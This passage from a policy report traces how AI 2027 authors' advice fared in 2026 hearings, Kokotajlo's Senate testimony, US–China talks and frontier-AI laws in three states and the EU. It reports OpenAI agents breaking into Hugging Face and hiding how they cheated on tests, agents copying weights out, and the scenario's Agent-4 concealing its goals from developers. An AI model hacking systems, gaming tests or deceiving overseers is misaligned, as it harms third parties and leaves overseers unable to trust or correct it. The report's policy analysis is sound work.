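One exchange suggests why concern did not turn into support for slowing down. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, then asked whether work on safety would make America lose the race. Clark said he saw no trade-off so far, because safety features help sell AI just as airbags help sell cars. Mahnken said that too much emphasis on safety would "absolutely" reduce speed. Clark's comparison works for faults that customers notice and dislike, but is less helpful for a model like Agent-4, which impresses its users while hiding its goals, and which its developers could make safer only by stopping its work.

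The House Oversight Committee held a less formal roundtable on 16 April 2026. Anthropic had recently limited access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and many members were uneasy about it. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reproduces a news account that does not mention AI 2027.

Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill everyone but wanted the government to fund serious safety research. Beall, again on the panel, warned that the country could lose its edge in AI if Congress neglected national security. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would pass sensible protections in time.

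The members also worried about pornographic deepfakes, energy use and chatbots handling sensitive government data. John McGuire, a Republican, feared that an AI might refuse to let American forces take lethal action because it had reached its own moral conclusions. The *AI 2027* authors might see such a refusal as a safeguard in some cases, because they want AI systems to refuse illegal orders and take no part in a coup. Politicians can therefore agree that people should control AI but disagree about when it should obey.

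### From Plan A to the Senate

The AI Futures Project did not expect officials to welcome "AI 2040: Plan A" when it came out in July 2026. Kokotajlo told Axios that the group should recommend the best policy it could, even to an audience that was "probably not going to listen". The Axios article included no reaction from government officials. Legal scholars took an interest, and Lawfare interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast it produces with the University of Texas law school.

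An accident in the same month, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, got far more attention in Washington. The President's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing on it. Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu proposed a law that would let officials order companies to shut down dangerous models, according to a news report republished by Lieu's office. Moran had already been asking about automated AI research a year before the break-in.

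In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation, which the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* linked to the hack and to a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Independent Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties. The announced speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. None of them wrote AI 2027, though Cotra had publicly supported Plan A's proposal to open up AI research.

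The authors' best-documented briefing of legislators was Kokotajlo's testimony on 30 September, at a hearing Hawley chaired on attacks by AI agents. He published his opening remarks as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He said there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate all AI research by the end of 2028. People would then be like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AI systems, he said, and would depend on those systems to explain what was going on.

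The first of Kokotajlo's two immediate recommendations was much greater transparency. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had spent only six days at OpenAI and could look into only one of several incidents with rogue agents. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

Second, he recommended moving computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%. The companies could use the rest to serve customers, lower prices and study safety.

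This would leave a fifth as much compute for research. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb implies that an intelligence explosion would then take about three and a half times as long. The effect would fade as companies bought more chips. Once a company's total compute had grown fivefold, 10% of it would equal the original 50%. A lasting slowdown would require lowering the percentage over time or limiting total compute.

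Kokotajlo also suggested a way to test suspicions like Vance's. He said that if Anthropic and OpenAI were sincere about slowing down, their progress toward automated research would measurably slow. If it didn't, people could conclude that the companies were calling for regulation to protect themselves. Outsiders would need reliable figures on that progress to apply the test, so it depends on his first recommendation.

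His opening remarks did not mention Plan A or China, but the senators soon raised China. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Gary Peters, a Democrat, as saying policymakers are caught "between a rock and a hard place" because China might not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, was more certain that China would not pause. Vance had raised the same objection sixteen months earlier, and it persisted despite Plan A and the Hugging Face break-in.

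Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, questioned the objection. He said it seemed odd to assume that China's government would let rogue AI agents run loose when it severely restricts the internet and social media. This is a good reason to ask what Chinese leaders want before ruling out a deal, but it doesn't show that they would slow down by themselves, and in AI 2027 the Chinese company DeepCent doesn't slow down.

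Hawley was more interested in liability. He thought companies should pay for the damage their AI systems cause, in line with ordinary American law. A reader who watched the hearing recalled Kokotajlo saying that liability was necessary but not enough, because companies have so much to gain by reaching AGI first and penalties come long after the harm. Liability also wouldn't help in the scenario's race ending, because no one survives to bring a lawsuit.

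Other witnesses described to the senators much of the same danger as the scenario. METR's president, Chris Painter, said that about 700 agents had taken part in the break-in, and that agents had spent days trying to hide how they cheated on their tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that companies could fully automate AI research within two years. When Gallego asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Any of these witnesses, or the incident itself, could have persuaded the senators who came away worried.

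### Trump, the task force and the talks with China

President Trump's public position changed several times that autumn. In mid-September, the Associated Press reported, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Sunil quotes a social media post in which Trump attacked Amodei and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In early November, according to Reuters, he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

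Trump moved from ridiculing the danger to accepting that some of it was real, but he did not adopt the authors' advice. He gave no sign that AI 2027 had influenced him. The break-in, the warnings from company leaders and the researcher's resignation from Anthropic were all more recent than the scenario and received heavy coverage that autumn.

Between these statements, on 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence would lead it and that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would be members. At least one member has therefore read AI 2027, but there is no public evidence that the authors proposed or advised the task force.

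A task force led by the head of the intelligence agencies could help with parts of Plan A, since the agencies would have to look for hidden data centres and judge whether China was cheating. But those agencies are used to keeping secrets, and Kokotajlo has argued against secrecy since 2025. The authors would want to know whether the task force will publish its findings and consult outside scientists.

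The talks with China came closest to the subject of Plan A. After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

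Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even if both governments keep to it, the agreement won't limit how companies develop AI. OpenBrain could follow such a rule and still let Agent-4 design its successor.

No public evidence connects the authors with these talks either, and the two governments have many other reasons to discuss AI. The results are still relevant to the authors' advice, because the usual objection to Plan A is that China would never negotiate. The Shenzhen meeting shows that both leaders will at least discuss limits, but it gives little indication of whether they would accept inspections. Even the mutual inspections that Marsh proposed as a modest first step would require much more than a dialogue and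 an incident channel.

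## Which of the recommendations have become law?

Three American states and the European Union now require frontier AI companies to report serious incidents and explain how they manage catastrophic risk, which the AI Futures Project supports. None of these rules requires a public notice when an unreleased model reaches a major new capability, the measure that Kokotajlo and Ball listed first in Time. The state laws also don't let officials order a company to slow down.

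| Recommendation | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice of new internal capabilities | No; companies send officials confidential summaries of risks from internal use | No; companies send officials forecasts of when they will reach the next risk level |
| Published model specs and system prompts | No | Companies give both to officials but need not publish them |
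| Published safety cases | No; companies publish their safety procedures, and summaries of risk assessments when they release a model | Companies give officials a detailed justification; the public gets a summary at most |
| Government oversight | Officials receive reports; Illinois also requires private audits | Officials can demand information and access to models |
| Power to slow development | Only through a company's duty to follow its own procedures | Companies agree to stop if they judge the risk unacceptable; officials can recall a model |

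Whistleblower protection, the remaining measure in the op-ed, has become law in a narrower form than Kokotajlo and Ball wanted.

### Who has to do what, and how fast

The state laws closely resemble the recommendations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. The strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides on safeguards, protects its model weights and handles risks from models it uses internally. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. New York and Illinois copied most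 of this wording.

The European rules come from the AI Act of 2024. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can comply with it. The Code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, with a current threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American one. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they obey the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed.

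| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of main duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of revenue |
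| Models used only inside the company | Confidential summaries, usually every three months | Confidential summaries, usually every three months | Confidential summaries, usually every three months | Companies must assess the risk, but owe a full report only when they release a model |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other incidents, the difference between California's 15-day deadline and the other two states' 72-hour deadline would matter a great deal in *AI 2027*. With a progress multiplier of 50, OpenBrain makes about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress in 15 days, and about five months of it in 72 hours.

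The states also define a reportable incident narrowly, as one involving death, injury, catastrophic damage or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so whether California's definition covers the break-in depends mostly on whether the agents' attempts to hide their cheating count as this kind of deception. The European Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, and doesn't require proof of deception.

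The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 fit these definitions even less well, because a model that finds a weakness has not yet harmed anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI told the federal government about the discoveries, but SB 53 did not clearly require the companies to tell California.

New York went furthest in creating an overseer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by frontier AI companies. These companies may not develop or run a frontier model in New York without filing a statement with the office. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement mainly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

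The office's power to write rules may prove more important. The office can consider new reporting or publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. A state official could therefore propose something like Kokotajlo and Ball's capability notice without a new statute, although a company might challenge such a rule in court.

### Models that never leave the company

Kokotajlo worries most about the months before a model's release, and the laws are weakest during that period. All three state laws require a company to publish a report on a model only when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to someone outside the company for ordinary use. In AI 2027, OpenBrain never releases Agent-4, so these laws would never require it to publish a report on that model.

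OpenBrain would still have to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using Agent-4 internally, usually every three months. If AI made algorithmic progress 50 times faster, three months would bring as much of it as twelve and a half years at the ordinary rate. SB 53 lets a company choose another reasonable schedule, but New York's office has to agree to any change. These summaries are exempt from public records requests in all three states.

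Lawmakers removed assessments of internally used models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements, according to a California Legislature analysis of the amendments. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

A company like OpenBrain could also avoid state reporting in two ways. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and the federal government. OpenBrain works under a Defense Department contract, so a secrecy clause in that contract might override its duty to report to California. New York's law has no such exception, but it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in that state, so a company could avoid it by keeping a secret model's servers and staff elsewhere.

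European officials would learn more, but only when the company releases a model. A model report has to describe how the company uses the model to develop or oversee other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with help from AI. It should also mention changes that affect safety, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. In the scenario, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Agent-3 in July 2027. If it sold that model in Europe, its report would have to cover plans through January 2028. This could give officials an early hint of Agent-4, but the Code requires only a high-level description of future plans.

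The Code also partly matches Kokotajlo's proposal for 10,000 outside researchers. Companies must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This protects critics well, but evaluators get access after a model's release, and Kokotajlo thinks much of the danger may come before that, inside the company.

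The AI Futures Project praised the Code in *Only the US can make us ready for AGI*, a 2025 post on the AI Futures blog, but also raised the problem of internal models. It expects companies to sell fewer of their best models as AGI approaches, because they will gain more by using the computing power for their own research. European officials would then get fewer reports and lose their leverage, because a company that had nearly stopped selling would be little affected by a fine based on revenue and could leave the European market.

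Even so, the post argues that the Code could have lasting effects. Companies would still have the safety teams, plans and relationships with outside testers they had built to comply with it. The US government could also ask for the documents in an emergency instead of waiting for companies to write them.

### Frameworks and safety cases

The published frameworks describe what a company does about risk in general. Kokotajlo and Ball wanted safety cases, each of which is an argument about one particular model.

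Suppose OpenBrain's framework requires a committee to review tests for deception before the company uses a new model extensively. OpenBrain could comply by holding the review, whichever way the committee voted. Writing a safety case for Agent-4 would be much harder, because OpenBrain would have to explain why anyone should trust tests that had failed to detect misalignment its own team had planted.

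The summaries that companies publish with each release are closer to a safety case because each covers one model, but a summary can list tests and results without explaining why they are enough. A company may also redact its documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

The European Code comes much closer. Before releasing a model, a company has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its margin for error. It also has to name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail and explain how it decided to go ahead. For each relevant test, it has to supply at least five random samples so that officials can see what the model did, not only its score.

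These documents go to the EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary, with sensitive material removed by the company, if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The op-ed instead proposed that scientists and the public read the argument, with no regulator approving it. The European arrangement depends on how well the AI Office's staff check the reasoning, because few other people can.

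The Code also requires companies to give the AI Office each model's spec, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse to discuss, and its system prompt. AI Futures welcomed this on its blog as a step toward openness, but users still can't compare a chatbot's behaviour with its spec, because only officials get to read it.

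In the United States, a company could use SB 53 to make a voluntary promise legally binding. If its framework committed it to publishing a safety case for every model, breaking that commitment would violate the law. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. That rule would apply to a voluntary safety case, but probably not to a published spec that hid a political bias, because political bias is not a catastrophic risk.

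### What Illinois's auditors will check

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California's earlier law, SB 53, does not require them, although a version analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the small industry of AI auditors time to grow. New York also dropped audits from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

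The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and other material it reasonably needs. The developer can make the auditor read this material on the developer's premises and can forbid note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

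This removes one weakness of METR's reviews, their dependence on the companies' goodwill. But the company still chooses its auditor, and state officials also have to work from a redacted report.

The audit also has a narrower purpose. The auditor has to say whether the company substantially complied with the law, describe any important departures and assess the company's internal controls, but doesn't have to say whether the models are safe. An Illinois auditor could find Anthropic fully compliant without addressing METR's doubts about its risk report.

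Audits could become more useful if companies made firmer commitments in their frameworks, because auditors would have more to check. But the audit requirement begins in January 2028, a month after superintelligence arrives in the scenario's race ending.

### Can any of these rules make a company stop?

Companies sometimes promise in their frameworks not to train or use a model until certain safeguards are ready. California's SB 53 makes such a promise legally binding, as do laws in New York and Illinois. The attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its promise.

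A company can easily escape this duty because it writes its own framework and can change it. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. OpenBrain could weaken its framework on the day of the committee's vote, keep using Agent-4, and publish the change and its reasons a month later. By then it would have made about four more years of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace. A rule that changes take effect only after publication would prevent this and put little burden on a careful company.

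A stronger clause in the European Code commits signatories to developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This includes internal use. Each company defines what is acceptable, but it has to justify its criteria to the AI Office and allow a margin for error.

EU officials have been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three American states. A recall affects only what the company sells in Europe, so it would not stop an American company from using the same model for research at home.

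### The federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law like any of these. Three broad proposals were before it in early December 2026, and Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, would set no binding federal safety standards, so companies would have less guidance about what the regulator expected until it tried to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go beyond the op-ed by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. But that requirement would not apply to Agent-4, which OpenBrain never tries to release in AI 2027.

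The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to what the authors want. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a model long before its release. This resembles the expert agencies Kokotajlo recommends. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, a measure Kokotajlo considers necessary but not sufficient.

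The draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. This is the closest any of the three comes to Plan A's shared ceiling on capabilities. The draft would cover only the American half of such an arrangement, but Kokotajlo might accept that as a first step.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, which could be too late given the AI Futures Project's November forecast. Lawmakers could give the evaluators access immediately and allow the regulator more time to write detailed rules.

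The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further than the authors recommend. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill is closer to the halt MIRI proposes than to Plan A.

Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would reach existing systems. In November, Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI. That is closer to the authors' advice, since the first principle of Plan A is to forbid an intelligence explosion. Lawmakers would have to define the ban carefully. AI already helps with much of the ordinary programming at AI companies, so a ban on all such help would stop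 far more than an intelligence explosion. A ban on only fully automated research might take effect too late.

### Did the authors influence these laws?

The laws and the recommendations overlap, but there is little evidence that one caused the other. SB 53 dates from January 2025, three months before the AI Futures Project published AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Ball's op-ed predates the bill and could have influenced it, but the official record points to other sources.

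After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts that published its final report in June 2025. In SB 53's opening findings, the Legislature credits the group with recommending sound principles, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the law as adopting key elements of the group's report. Another California Legislature analysis lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors.

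Anthropic proposed similar rules in July 2025, in a transparency framework that would have made the largest developers publish their safety procedures and summaries of their tests. Companies had been publishing such procedures voluntarily since September 2023, when Anthropic released its first, and the legislature called this an industry best practice in SB 53's findings. The law largely makes every large developer do what several already did. It doesn't include the op-ed's more unusual request, that companies give notice as soon as they observe a new capability.

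The history of New York's law also makes it hard to show that the scenario had a strong influence. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, two months after AI 2027 appeared. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it that December and approved an amended version in March 2026. The final text closely follows California's law, and Illinois then used much of the same language. The three similar laws are therefore weaker evidence of the authors' influence than three independently written laws would be.

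The European Code arose separately, from the AI Act. The AI Futures Project praised the Code after its publication, but this does not show that the group had shaped it.

The legislative record does contain one clear reference to Kokotajlo's advocacy. In its 2024 analysis of SB 1047, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill would strengthen the "weak obligations" criticised in the open letter he had signed. Newsom vetoed the bill, but it led to the working group and then to SB 53. This suggests that Kokotajlo contributed indirectly to SB 53, along with the other signatories and everyone who worked on the two bills.

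A proposal that the authors made first and that later appeared in a bill would be stronger evidence of influence. Monitored access for 10,000 researchers would be distinctive enough, as would a cap on the share of computing power a company may use for research, but no enacted law contains either. Congressional staff could also say where they got an idea, or publish drafts of the SAFE AI Act from before and after Kokotajlo's Senate testimony on 30 September. If limits on the growth of capabilities appeared only in the later drafts, his testimony would be a plausible cause, though the July letter in which AI company employees asked for tools to pace development could also explain the change.
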